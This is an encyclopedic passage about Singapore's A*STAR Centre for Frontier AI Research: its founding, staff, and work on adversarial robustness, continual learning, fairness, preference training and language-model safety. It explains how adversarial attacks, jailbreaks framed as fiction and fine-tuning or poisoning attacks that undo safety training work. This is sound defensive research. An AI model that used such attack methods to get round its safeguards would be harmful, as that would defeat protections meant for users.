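# The A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research in Singapore

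## Founding, leadership and staff from 2022

The A*STAR Centre for Frontier AI Research (the Centre) does fundamental research on artificial intelligence (AI) within the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), Singapore's lead public sector research and development agency. Ivor Tsang, a machine learning researcher, has directed it since January 2022. Its scientists study how models learn from scarce or faulty data, how well models perform in conditions their training did not cover and, more recently, how to make language models and AI agents safe. A*STAR shortens the name to CFAR, which is also the acronym of the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation familiar to many people in AI safety. Since July 2026 the Centre has been part of the A*STAR Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (IAIC), a merger of two older institutes.

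### Why an applied agency set up a basic research centre

Much of A*STAR's AI work is for particular users, such as factories, transport operators, hospitals or schools. A*STAR calls this applied and translational research and does much of it jointly with companies, public agencies and universities. It launched the Centre to lead "use-inspired basic research" across its institutes, which pursues fundamental questions that arise from practical needs. One of A*STAR's examples is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. A*STAR's *Fundamental AI* says that applied projects rely on general models, methods and theory, and that the agency wanted to concentrate research on those in one place.

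From August 2021 to January 2023, Ong Yew Soon, then A*STAR's chief AI scientist, led the team behind *A Foundational Research Capabilities Report on New Foundations of AI* (2023), a study for the National Research Foundation, the state body that funds and plans much of Singapore's research. The team observed that AI researchers were mostly scaling up models, which takes a great deal of data and computing power. For the short term, they advised Singapore to invest heavily in computing infrastructure. For the long term, they recommended basic research towards models that need far less computing power and are safe, resilient and "rationalizable", meaning that people can follow the reasoning behind a model's behaviour. They suggested new institutes or programmes devoted to these themes.

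The study is good evidence of what the Centre's founders thought, but weaker evidence that anyone else was asking for such a centre. Ong was the Centre's adviser, another team member, Cheston Tan, worked there, and the report came out about a month after the official opening. Later, in Ethos' *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* (2025), Bernice Khoo of the digital ministry and Marvin Lee of the National Research Foundation called the study a key reference for Singapore's AI research priorities.

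Prestige was also an open motive. The Centre's mission in A*STAR's *Vision & Mission* includes creating "a new AI Peak of Excellence for A*STAR" and winning visibility at home and abroad. Ong's team had advised Singapore to develop performance indicators that go beyond publications and assess real-world impact, but the Centre still presents itself largely through publications. Of the twenty items dated 2026 in A*STAR's *News*, thirteen announce papers accepted at conferences.

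A*STAR did not include a budget in its announcement of the Centre's opening. Malay Mail (2026) reported more than S$500 million of investment in AI research between 2019 and 2023, but that sum covers all of Singapore and does not show the Centre's share.

### The opening and the three founding areas

A*STAR dates the Centre to 2022, but gives 2021 on a page for doctoral applicants. There is some evidence for both. The oldest items in the Centre's archive in A*STAR's *News* are a research grant of 1 October 2021 and a national fellowship for the computer vision researcher Basura Fernando that November. Tsang took over as director in January 2022. That summer A*STAR advertised two funds, one for early-career researchers, to recruit people who would pursue their own directions in fundamental AI. Applications to the main fund closed on 1 August. The Centre officially opened on 7 December 2022,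 at a symposium where A*STAR named three research areas.

For artificial general intelligence, A*STAR promised AI that would "think and reason in a more human-like fashion". It planned to integrate separate cognitive functions, such as object recognition and reasoning, into models that generalise what they learn and cope with unexpected situations. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier, and A*STAR's description mentions machine learning, deep learning and computer vision but not language models.

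Within a couple of years, most research under this heading, at the Centre and elsewhere, involved foundation models. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Examples include large language models, as well as vision-language models, which handle images and text together. Developers usually adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a few thousand radiology reports. Fine-tuning changes the parameters that hold the model's earlier abilities, so the model can get worse at old tasks as it improves at the new one. Continual learning is the study of how to avoid this when tasks or categories arrive one after another.

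Work on **resilient and safe AI** was meant to produce safer and more robust models that could recover from distribution shift, with self-driving vehicles and automated diagnosis as the main examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A diagnostic model trained on scans from one hospital may do badly on images from another hospital's machine, even if nobody has tampered with them.

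Deliberate attacks on AI models became a large part of the Centre's work, though they do not appear in the 2022 description. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard formulation, the attacker has a classifier f and an input x with the correct label y, and looks for a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, such that f(x + δ) ≠ y. The limit keeps the altered image looking the same to a person. The equivalent for language models is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should prevent, for example by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do.

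The **sustainable AI** area aimed to cut the carbon emissions and computing needs of AI itself, through models that use less data and fewer resources, and to apply AI to environmental and climate problems through digital modelling and simulation. An early project by Joey Zhou, now the Centre's deputy director, addressed the first aim. Zhou proposed to optimise data, algorithm and hardware together so that a complete AI system could run on a small device. A*STAR supported the project with S$900,000 from its internal Central Research Fund for 2022 to 2024, according to Zhou's curriculum vitae, *Joey Tianyi Zhou* (2026).

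By May 2024 A*STAR had added two areas to the original three: theory and optimisation, and AI for science. It has since recast them as four "pillars", its word for the Centre's main research themes.

### Tsang, Ong and Zhou

Tsang came to Singapore from the University of Technology Sydney, where he was professor of artificial intelligence and research director of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute. According to A*STAR's *Prof Ivor Tsang*, his interests include transfer learning, weak supervision, generative models and data with extremely large numbers of features or labels. Transfer learning uses what a model has learned on one task or dataset to improve its performance on another. Weak supervision means training on labels that are incomplete, imprecise or partly wrong, as they usually are outside the laboratory. Tsang won a best student paper award at the computer vision conference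 CVPR in 2010 for work on transfer learning, and a "most influential paper" award for work on noisy labels from NeurIPS 2018, one of the main machine learning conferences.

Tsang's background in transfer learning suits the centre's founding emphasis on resilience, because transfer learning and distribution shift both concern a gap between the data available for training and the data a model will be used on. Since 2024 he has also led a national project on trustworthy foundation models, part of Singapore's National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme. He also oversees national programmes in materials design and maritime AI. In April 2026 he became associate editor-in-chief for machine learning at *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* (TPAMI), a leading journal in the field, according to A*STAR's *Professor Ivor Tsang Appointed Associate Editor-in-Chief of TPAMI*.

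Ong has no line position at the Centre, but A*STAR's *Clarivate's List of Highly Cited Researchers 2025* describes him as its adviser and as "instrumental in establishing" it. He is a professor at Nanyang Technological University and was A*STAR's chief AI scientist from May 2019 until 2026, when he became a Distinguished AI Fellow there. He specialises in evolutionary computation, which searches for good solutions by repeatedly generating many candidates, keeping the better ones and varying them. A*STAR's *Prof Ong Yew Soon* also lists optimisation across several tasks at once, and physics-informed AI, which builds known physical laws into a model.

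Zhou, the deputy director since 2024, received a doctorate from Nanyang in 2015 and joined A*STAR in 2017. On the personal website *Joey Tianyi Zhou*, Zhou describes a focus on making AI efficient and robust "from a data perspective". This work has produced a long series of papers on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a much smaller synthetic one that trains a model almost as well. Zhou's best-known safety paper, *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2020), written with Di Jin, Zhijing Jin and Peter Szolovits, predates the Centre. It applied adversarial examples to text by replacing words with near-synonyms until a language model misclassified the passage. Zhou counts about 1,800 citations for it. At A*STAR's Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, Zhou also leads an "attack team" that makes deepfake videos to test whether people and detection software can spot them.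 In 2026 Zhou also took a tenured post at Singapore Management University and became head of an IAIC department for AI agents.

All three contributed to the Centre's most visible early partnership, with the engineering association IEEE. The panel at the Centre's 2022 opening already included the president and president-elect of IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society, which covers Ong's field. The second IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence met at Marina Bay Sands on 25–27 June 2024. Tsang, Ong and Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales were general co-chairs, and Zhou was a workshop chair. A*STAR's *2024 IEEE Conference on Artificial Intelligence* puts attendance at over 800. Masashi Sugiyama, who directs the Japanese AI centre RIKEN AIP, was programme co-chair, and RIKEN AIP's *Event Recap* (2024) describes a meeting about specific industrial uses of AI. A*STAR teams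 likewise presented two systems for aircraft maintenance and a generative model that handles speech, text and video. The conference made the Centre's leaders better known as organisers, but it did not showcase basic research.

### Staff, students and departures

A*STAR staffed the Centre partly with people it already employed. An early staff list, A*STAR's *Our Team*, has nine investigators, two early career investigators and twelve adjunct members. Several are listed with a home institute, either the Institute for Infocomm Research or the Institute of High Performance Computing, which later merged into IAIC. Zhou and Cheston Tan, for example, came from High Performance Computing. The Centre was an additional affiliation for these scientists, so its size is hard to state and its output is hard to separate from that of those institutes.

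Among the investigators, Fernando works on understanding video, Nancy F. Chen on speech and language, Atsushi Nitanda on the mathematics of optimisation, Li Xiaoli on data mining and Ooi Chin Chun on physics-informed models. Guo Qing, one of the early career investigators, studied adversarial attacks on computer vision. Tan was interested in AI that interacts more naturally with people. He had recruited researchers for A*STAR's previous AI initiative, according to BrightSparks' *Breaking Through New Frontiers*.

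Research scientists rank below the investigators, and at least some of their jobs are tied to competitive grants. A*STAR advertised for a scientist in safe and trustworthy AI to help Zhou deliver two funded programmes on schedule. One is about tracing deepfakes to the models that made them, and the other is about privacy in shared data. Zhou's curriculum vitae lists the two grants at almost exactly S$1 million each. A post at a centre for fundamental research can therefore involve project milestones, which may be what "use-inspired" means in practice.

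Students and visitors make up much of the workforce, at least in Zhou's group. Zhou's website, with papers up to 2025, lists four scientists, two engineers and four doctoral students (one person appears in both of the last two lists), against roughly thirty interns and visiting scholars. They arrive by several routes:

| Route | Who it is for | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated PhD students | Doctoral students who share the Centre's interests | Access to the Centre's researchers and to practical problems |
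| CFAR Internship Award for Research Excellence | Undergraduates from second year and master's students at local institutions | At least eight weeks in the vacation; strong grades |
| A*STAR Computing and Information Science Scholarship | PhD students in computing | Monthly stipend and up to four years' funding |
| SINGA scholarship | International PhD students | Up to four years' fees and stipend, plus travel and settling-in grants |

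The internship is the Centre's own scheme, and A*STAR's *Internship* confirms that it ran in 2026. The two scholarships belong to A*STAR as a whole. A*STAR does not award degrees, so SINGA students have supervisors at both A*STAR and a Singapore university, which awards the doctorate (A*STAR, 2024). A*STAR's *Affiliated PhD Students* describes the looser affiliation scheme as an exchange in which students get expertise and real problems to work on, and the Centre gets new ideas and a supply of future researchers.

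Turnover has been considerable. A*STAR names fifteen alumni, ten of whom had joined in 2022. Six left in 2024, three in 2025 and six in 2026. Three of the eleven investigators on the early staff list are among them. Foo Chuan Sheng and Guo left in 2025, and Tan left in 2026. A turnover rate can't be calculated without dated totals for the whole staff, and short stays are common among junior researchers anywhere. Leaving the Centre also doesn't always mean leaving A*STAR, which now lists Tan as head of IAIC's department for embodied AI and robotics.

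## Research on robust, adaptable and efficient models from 2022

*Resilient & Safe AI*, A*STAR's undated description of an area of the Centre's early research, defines a "safe" model as one that withstands shifts in its data and a "resilient" model as one that recovers after a shift makes it fail. The shifts include deliberate attacks, such as adversarial examples or data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training set. A*STAR planned research on attacks and defences, robustness to shifts, continual learning and explainable AI, which was meant to let engineers understand a model's decisions well enough to fix faults and build in fail-safes.

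This narrow sense of "safe" covers models that make mistakes, but not models that competently do something harmful. The Centre later worked on some problems of the second kind in its research on language models and agents.

### Why small changes matter

A linear classifier shows how a change too small to notice can alter a model's answer. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image a cat if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, so no single pixel matters much.

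An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and darken every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, so 10,000 of them raise it by 3. An image that scored −2 now scores 1 and is classified as a cat. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

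Deep neural networks often behave almost linearly over small changes to their input. The attacker uses the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each pixel, in place of a linear model's weights. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that increases the error and trims the total change back to the permitted limit.

### Attacks on self-driving vehicles

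Physical attacks alter objects in the world, for example with a printed patch, and have to work from different distances and angles. The national programme AI Singapore ran a funding competition on these attacks, the Robust AI Grand Challenge, with the defence research organisation DSO National Laboratories and a technology directorate of the Ministry of Defence. Entrants had to design vision systems for self-driving vehicles that could recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after a physical attack, so a system that was right 90% of the time before an attack had to be right at least 72% of the time under it. AI Singapore's *Robust AI Grand Challenge* lists three tasks: detecting objects, estimating depth from a pair of cameras, and labelling every part of an image by type, such as road or pedestrian.

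The organisers chose three teams, two from Nanyang Technological University and one from the National University of Singapore, according to Wiley Industry News' *Robust computer vision systems for autonomous vehicles* (2023). The Centre joined one of the Nanyang teams. Liu Yang of Nanyang led the project, and Guo Qing, then at the Centre, was one of six co-principal investigators, according to A*STAR's *AI Singapore Grand Challenge in Robust AI*. The Centre was also linked to the National University's project through its adviser, Ong, who was one of five A*STAR co-investigators. AI Singapore's *Development of Stable, Robust and Secure Intelligent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* describes that project as an attempt to adjust a vehicle's neural network in real time to counter attacks. Zhen, another of the five, dates it to 2023–2025 (*grants*).

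Liu's team argued that existing attacks varied only one or two physical factors at a time, while most defences used a single camera view or type of sensor. They planned to build a neural implicit representation of the vehicle's surroundings, a network that learns a scene as a continuous whole instead of storing separate pictures. This would let them vary the weather, light, moving cars and street structures together to produce more realistic attacks, and develop defences that compare several cameras and sensors. AI Singapore's *Towards Building Unified Autonomous Vehicle Scene Representation for Physical AV Adversarial Attacks* presents this approach as a replacement for ad hoc methods tied to particular tasks or models.

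Researchers at the Singapore Institute of Technology (SIT) also took part in the challenge and expected to test their solutions on DSO's own vehicle, according to SIT's *Shaping Future Robust Autonomous Vehicles*. A*STAR announced the Centre's grant but not a result, and it is unclear whether any team reached 80%.

A platform for testing vehicles does seem to exist. Zhang Jie, a scientist at the Centre, described it in *Advancing Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2025), slides for an August talk. Zhang called it Singapore's largest and most comprehensive platform for evaluating the robustness of autonomous vehicles, and counted at least 19 attacks, 13 defences, 14 models and 6 datasets. Zhang also mentioned physical tests at a national centre. In one example, a fake person makes a car slow down or brake on a bridge. In another, someone carrying a patch over a crossing disrupts the car's depth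 estimate. Zhang named the Ministry of Defence as organiser, which suggests a connection with the Grand Challenge. All of this is the group's own account, and the slides include no measurements of how well the defences worked.

The Centre's researchers have also published several papers on physical attacks against vehicle sensors and other vision systems, including some listed in A*STAR's *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025* and *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*.

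### Two defences for vision-language models

Much of the Centre's work on defences concerns CLIP, a widely used vision-language model. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for short texts such as "a photo of a dog". To classify an image, it picks the text whose embedding is most similar, so it can sort images into categories it was not trained to recognise. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. An attack shifts the image's embedding until a wrong text is the closest match.

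The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to find the most damaging small change to each training image, adjust the model so that it classifies the altered image correctly, and repeat. This takes a lot of computing and can damage the model's other abilities. In tests reported in *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), one common version raised CLIP's accuracy under attack from 2.7% to 26.5% but cut its accuracy on unaltered images from 61.5% to 40.3%.

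Self-Calibrated Consistency (SCC) leaves the model alone and repairs each image when it arrives. Du Jiawei of the Centre developed it with researchers in China and Sweden, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It extends an earlier method, the test-time counterattack, which adds a small change of its own to push an image's embedding away from wherever an attacker may have put it. Liu and colleagues found that this push could send the embedding towards another wrong category, and that the result varied when they flipped the image or added noise. Their method has four steps:

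1. Apply a short counterattack to the incoming image.
2. Make slightly different versions of the result by flipping it and adding noise. Average CLIP's predictions for them, and blend the category texts in proportion to those predictions. The blend serves as a provisional target.
3. Starting again from the incoming image, search for a small correction that brings its embedding closer to the target and pushes it away from the strongest competing category.
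4. Flip the corrected image and add noise again, average the predictions, and choose the category with the highest score.

Liu and colleagues tested SCC on 16 general datasets, with subjects such as pets, food, aircraft and satellite images, and six medical datasets. They used PGD on all 22 and also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, another method that searches for small, damaging changes, on the general datasets. A limit of 1/255 means that the attacker can change each pixel's value by at most 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

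| Test (average accuracy) | No defence | Earlier counterattack | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 general datasets, no attack | 61.5% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Same, PGD, limit 1/255 | 2.7% | 39.2% | 51.7% |
| Same, Carlini–Wagner, limit 1/255 | 3.5% | 38.2% | 49.4% |
| Same, PGD, limit 4/255 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 27.9% |
| 6 medical datasets, PGD, limit 1/255 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 34.0% |

The medical figures are for BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. With ordinary CLIP, SCC reached only 13.3% on those datasets under attack.

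Most of the improvement over the earlier counterattack comes from averaging over flipped and noisy versions. Averaging alone raised accuracy under PGD from 39.2% to 48.0%, while the blended target alone raised it to only 39.8%, and the two together raised it to 51.7%. The method derives the target from an image that an attacker has already altered. When Liu and colleagues used CLIP's predictions for the original images instead, average accuracy rose only to 53.6%.

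A bigger uncertainty is how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to CLIP's weights and gradients but not to the repair process. This reasonably models someone who downloads CLIP and prepares images against it, unaware that a particular service repairs them. An attacker who knew the process could look for image changes that survive it, and these tests do not show how often that would succeed. They also do not cover patches or other physical attacks, which do not have to be small or hard to see.

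*Robust SuperAlignment* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) addresses the different problem of making a strong model robust when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Junhao Dong was a student at the Centre, and Ong was a co-author. The paper starts from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's outputs and may outperform it. Researchers study this because people may eventually be unable to supply reliable labels for the most capable models.

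Dong and colleagues argue that ordinary weak-to-strong training does not pass on robustness because it normally contains no adversarial examples, so they add some, without human labels. Because the weak model's guidance can be wrong, they also adjust the weight given to different parts of it and refine the guidance itself. *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience* (2025), by the same group, studies the usual, opposite arrangement, in which a large, robust teacher trains a small student.

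Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that the method worked on various vision-language benchmarks, but the abstract does not name the attacks or give accuracy figures, so it has too little detail for a comparison with SCC. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026), by other researchers, includes the method as a baseline and notes that methods of this kind need extra computing to generate attacks or run a teacher model.

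The group's later work gives a general reason for caution about training on adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues found in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* that existing methods protected models fairly well against attacks aimed at narrow categories, such as "kit fox", but poorly against attacks aimed at broad ones, such as "carnivore". Robustness against one kind of attack may therefore be weak evidence of robustness against others, even when the permitted change to the image is the same.

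### Learning new categories without the old data

Defences like these belong to the "safe" half of the Centre's early definition, and continual learning to the "resilient" half, because it gives a model a way to recover. Analytic class-incremental learning, a branch of continual learning, calculates a classifier directly instead of adjusting it in many small steps.

The calculation is ridge regression, a standard statistical method. X is a table with one row of features per training example, and Y holds the correct labels. The classifier's weights W are

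W = (X'X + gI)⁻¹X'Y

where X' is X with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and g is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming too large. The useful property is that X'X and X'Y are both sums over the training examples. When new examples arrive, the model can add their contributions to the stored sums and recalculate W without the old examples.

Suppose there is a single feature, g = 1, and the first batch of data gives X'X = 3 and X'Y = 4. Then W = 4/(3 + 1) = 1. A second batch adds 4 to X'X and 8 to X'Y, so W becomes 12/(7 + 1) = 1.5. Training on both batches together would give the same answer. Training on the second batch alone would give 8/(4 + 1) = 1.6, because the first batch would have no influence.

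This guarantee covers only the final classifier. The features in X come from a neural network, and if that network changes, the stored sums no longer match the features it produces. Developers therefore usually train the network on the first task and freeze it, but its features may suit later tasks poorly. In *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "representation rigidity". In one trial, a popular fine-tuning method reached 90.6% final accuracy when they split a set of everyday images into 10 tasks, but only 3.4% with 20 tasks. A different fine-tuning method stayed at about 89%.

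VILA combines an image model, which is fine-tuned on the first task and then frozen, with CLIP, which stays frozen throughout. CLIP's broader set of features is meant to cover what the image model misses. Joining the two sets of features directly would let the image model's larger numbers dominate, so VILA scales both to the same length before the ridge regression. CLIP then compares the image with text descriptions of the most likely categories, and VILA adds each similarity to that category's score.

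Zhao and colleagues, who include Yu Xingrui and Tsang from the Centre, tested VILA on eight image benchmarks, some of which they divided into tasks in two ways. Its final accuracy averaged 85.1%, against 79.6% for the overall runner-up, and training took about seven minutes on a single graphics card. On car models, VILA scored 90.3% and the overall runner-up 70.2%, but another method that uses CLIP reached 89.5%. On birds, the overall runner-up was slightly more accurate than VILA. Adding the text comparison to the rest of the method raised accuracy by only 0.02 and 0.13 percentage points in two tests.

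CLIP's very large training set might have contained images like those in the benchmarks, which would inflate the results. To check, the team replaced CLIP's image network with DINOv2, a model that learns from images alone, and reported that VILA still performed well.

VILA also has drawbacks. The second network doubles the number of parameters, and the main stored matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, or about 268 million entries. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the first network may work badly if later tasks are very different. In their tests, every task in a sequence came from the same dataset. VILA also needs labelled examples of each new category, so somebody would have to notice that the world had changed and collect new data before the model could recover.

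### Fairness without demographic data

A model can also fail one group of people even when its average accuracy is high. In June 2026 A*STAR publicised a study of this problem by Jing Li, Tsang and others at the Centre and the Institute of High Performance Computing. Developers normally look for such failures by comparing results across gender, race or another characteristic, but privacy rules often keep that information out of the data. The team's paper, *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), therefore assumes that developers know only α, the smallest group's share of the population, and not who belongs to it.

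Researchers can estimate α with an anonymous survey. In one classic design, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and otherwise answers "yes" or "no" at random. If 20% of people belong to the group, about 35% will say "yes", 10% truthfully and 25% by chance. A researcher can work backwards from 35% to 20% without learning whether any particular person belongs.

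Many earlier methods gave more weight in training to the examples a model got most wrong, on the theory that these would include disadvantaged people. But those examples also include mislabelled records and outliers. The team's method, intrinsic reweighting, instead uses each example's gradient to measure its effect on the model. It gives more weight to examples whose effect matches what would help the worst-off group, and this also helps to remove outliers.

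*F(AI)rness without the full picture* (A*STAR, 2026) describes a method for making models fairer without using demographic labels in training. The method matched or beat existing ones on four standard benchmarks, and its results were comparable to those of models trained with demographic labels. The researchers still want to reduce its computing needs and make it work at larger scale. A company without demographic data could use the method but could not directly check whether the people it was meant to help were better off.

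### Smaller datasets and faster language models

The Centre's research on sustainable AI includes much work on distilling datasets into small synthetic ones. One of its results casts doubt on part of that work. Recent distillation methods rely on soft labels, in which a large trained model gives a probability for every category, such as 70% cat and 20% fox, instead of one answer. Xiao and He (2026) report in *Soft Label Pruning and Quantization for Large-Scale Dataset Distillation* that for ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs, these labels take up 30 to 40 times as much space as the compressed images.

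In *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025), later an ICML 2026 paper, He Yang of the Centre and colleagues compared distillation with pruning, which keeps a selection of the original images. When every method used soft labels, randomly selected real images trained models better than distilled images did, and images selected by pruning did better still. Much of distillation's apparent success may therefore come from the soft labels and the large model that produces them. The team proposed a pruning method that uses ordinary labels and avoids the overhead of soft ones.

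SpecForge, more of an engineering project, is open-source software for speculative decoding, which makes language models respond faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens (words or parts of words), and the large model checks them together instead of producing each one in turn. The speed-up depends on how often the large model accepts the proposed tokens, so it requires a good draft model, and few were available. Shenggui Li, a student at the Centre, was first author on *SpecForge* (2026), and Tsang was a co-author.

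The software trained a draft model for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight language model, up to 9.9 times faster. The team also released a set of draft models that made language models respond up to 4.48 times faster. Both figures measure speed, not energy use or carbon emissions. Faster responses can save energy on each request, but they also make it cheaper to run more requests.

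## Research on the safety of language models and agents from 2024

The Centre's early safety research was mostly about models that misread images. From 2024 its scientists also studied language models, whose failures include biased descriptions, dangerous instructions and invented facts. They then turned to agents, models that act over many steps and often have a memory and tools. A*STAR's *16 Papers Accepted at ICML 2025* (2025) lists work on both the old and new subjects: two defences for vision-language models, a method for keeping language models safe during customisation, and a defence against jailbreaks that spread from agent to agent.

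In *GenderCARE*, an early study from this period, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a gender-bias benchmark that tests whether a language model favours stereotyped descriptions of people, including transgender and non-binary people. They then reduced the bias by fine-tuning models on extra examples that counter the stereotypes. The first author was Kunsheng Tang of the University of Science and Technology of China. Of the ten authors, only Zhang Jie was at the Centre.

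### Training models on people's preferences

Developers often train a language model on people's preferences using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a popular method for this, compares the model with a fixed reference model, usually the version that training started from, to keep it from drifting too far. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that this comparison can weaken the training signal while the model still favours the rejected answer.

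For each pair, DPO minimises the loss

−log s(b(D − Dref))

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b is a positive constant. D is the model's margin, the log-probability it gives the preferred answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. Dref is the same margin for the reference model. A negative margin means that a model considers the rejected answer more likely.

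The weight s(−b(D − Dref)) determines how strongly a pair changes the model. Suppose b = 1, Dref = −2 and D = −1. The reference model gives the rejected answer about 7.4 times the probability of the preferred one, and training has cut that ratio to about 2.7. The rejected answer is still more likely, but the model has improved on the reference by D − Dref = 1, so the weight is only s(−1) = 0.27. Setting Dref to 0 raises the weight to s(1) = 0.73, almost three times as much. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the reference margin is −3 and the weight falls to 0.12.

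Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference margin (Dref) with 0 whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. About 45% of the pairs in a standard training set had a negative reference margin, even when the reference model had already been through preference training.

Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with eight other methods on versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open-weight language models. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. Each figure is the percentage of answers that a GPT-4 model rated above its own, adjusted for length. SimPO is a method that does not use a reference model.

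| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Only part of this improvement comes from the change to Dref. The tested version also used a better reference model and required a larger margin on every pair. On the Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points, and the change to Dref alone beat it by 4.7. The smaller gain is still good for a change to one line of code that adds almost nothing to training time.

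The main benchmarks measure how highly a judge rates the answers, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. HyPO also depends on the labels being mostly right. If someone has marked the wrong answer as preferred and the reference model correctly rates the other answer higher, DPO gives the pair less weight in training, while HyPO gives it more. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this could amplify errors in noisy data. Suqin Yuan led the work from the University of Sydney, and two of the seven authors, Yu Xingrui and Tsang, were at the Centre.

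### Keeping a model safe after fine-tuning

Preference training is a common way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which this happened even though the new data was harmless. One explanation is that refusal depends on a small part of the model's weights, which training on a new task overwrites. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune* that this explanation is contested, because other researchers have found that changes affecting safety do not separate cleanly from those affecting ability.

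The problem is difficult for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, since customers may upload anything. *Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes repairing the model after fine-tuning. The method estimates how much safety is damaged by the "delta", the difference between each weight before and after fine-tuning. It then keeps the set of changes that preserves the most usefulness while holding the total estimated damage under a limit.

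The method aims to keep the set of changes with the greatest total benefit whose total harm to safety stays within a limit. For example, if three changes have benefits of 5, 4 and 3 and harms of 4, 1 and 1, and the limit is 2, the best choice is to drop the most beneficial change and keep the other two, for a total benefit of 7. The remaining changes still do some harm, so the method finally adds a compensation vector, a further adjustment to the weights meant to offset that harm.

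Lu and colleagues report that Safe Delta preserved safety on four varied datasets without losing the benefits of harmless training data. Other researchers' results support the claim about safety better than the claim about usefulness. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) includes Safe Delta in a comparison on three small open models:

| Model | Attack success, ordinary fine-tuning | Attack success, Safe Delta | Utility, ordinary fine-tuning | Utility, Safe Delta |
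|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.5% | 4.0% | 61.6 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.5% | 0.5% | 72.5 | 59.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 82.5% | 0.0% | 68.9 | 79.9 |

Safe Delta reduced the attack success rate almost to its pre-fine-tuning level of 0% to 3%, but lowered the utility of two of the three models by more than 13 points. Lisa, a competing defence, let through slightly more attacks on two of the models and beat ordinary fine-tuning on utility for all three. The comparison comes from researchers proposing their own defence, who had less reason to find the best settings for Safe Delta.

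Safe Delta can also increase a model's usefulness. In tests reported in *TRACE* (2026), a Qwen model fine-tuned on a mixed dataset with school mathematics problems scored 78% on mathematics after Safe Delta and 59% with no defence. The effect evidently varies a good deal between models and tasks, so a provider would have to measure it in each case.

Safe Delta is hard to rank against its competitors. Seth and colleagues count more than thirty methods for repairing or preventing this kind of damage, and observe that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge. A special method may be unnecessary in some cases. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training choices often cause the loss of safety. They reduced the rate of unsafe responses, initially 16%, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size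 and number of training steps. This helps a careful developer with harmless data, but is less obviously useful to a provider whose customers may be malicious.

The Centre appears to have had a small part in Safe Delta. Ning Lu was the first author, and A*STAR lists only one of the eight authors, the Centre's adviser Ong, among its scientists.

### Training models to say "I don't know"

A model that refuses every dangerous request can still mislead people by inventing facts. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, rarely respond "I don't know". Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) found in *BARREL* that these models produced longer reasoning for factual questions they got wrong than for those they got right. Sometimes a model reasoned for a long time without reaching a conclusion and then guessed. In other cases it found the right answer early, but kept rechecking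 it and eventually changed to a wrong one.

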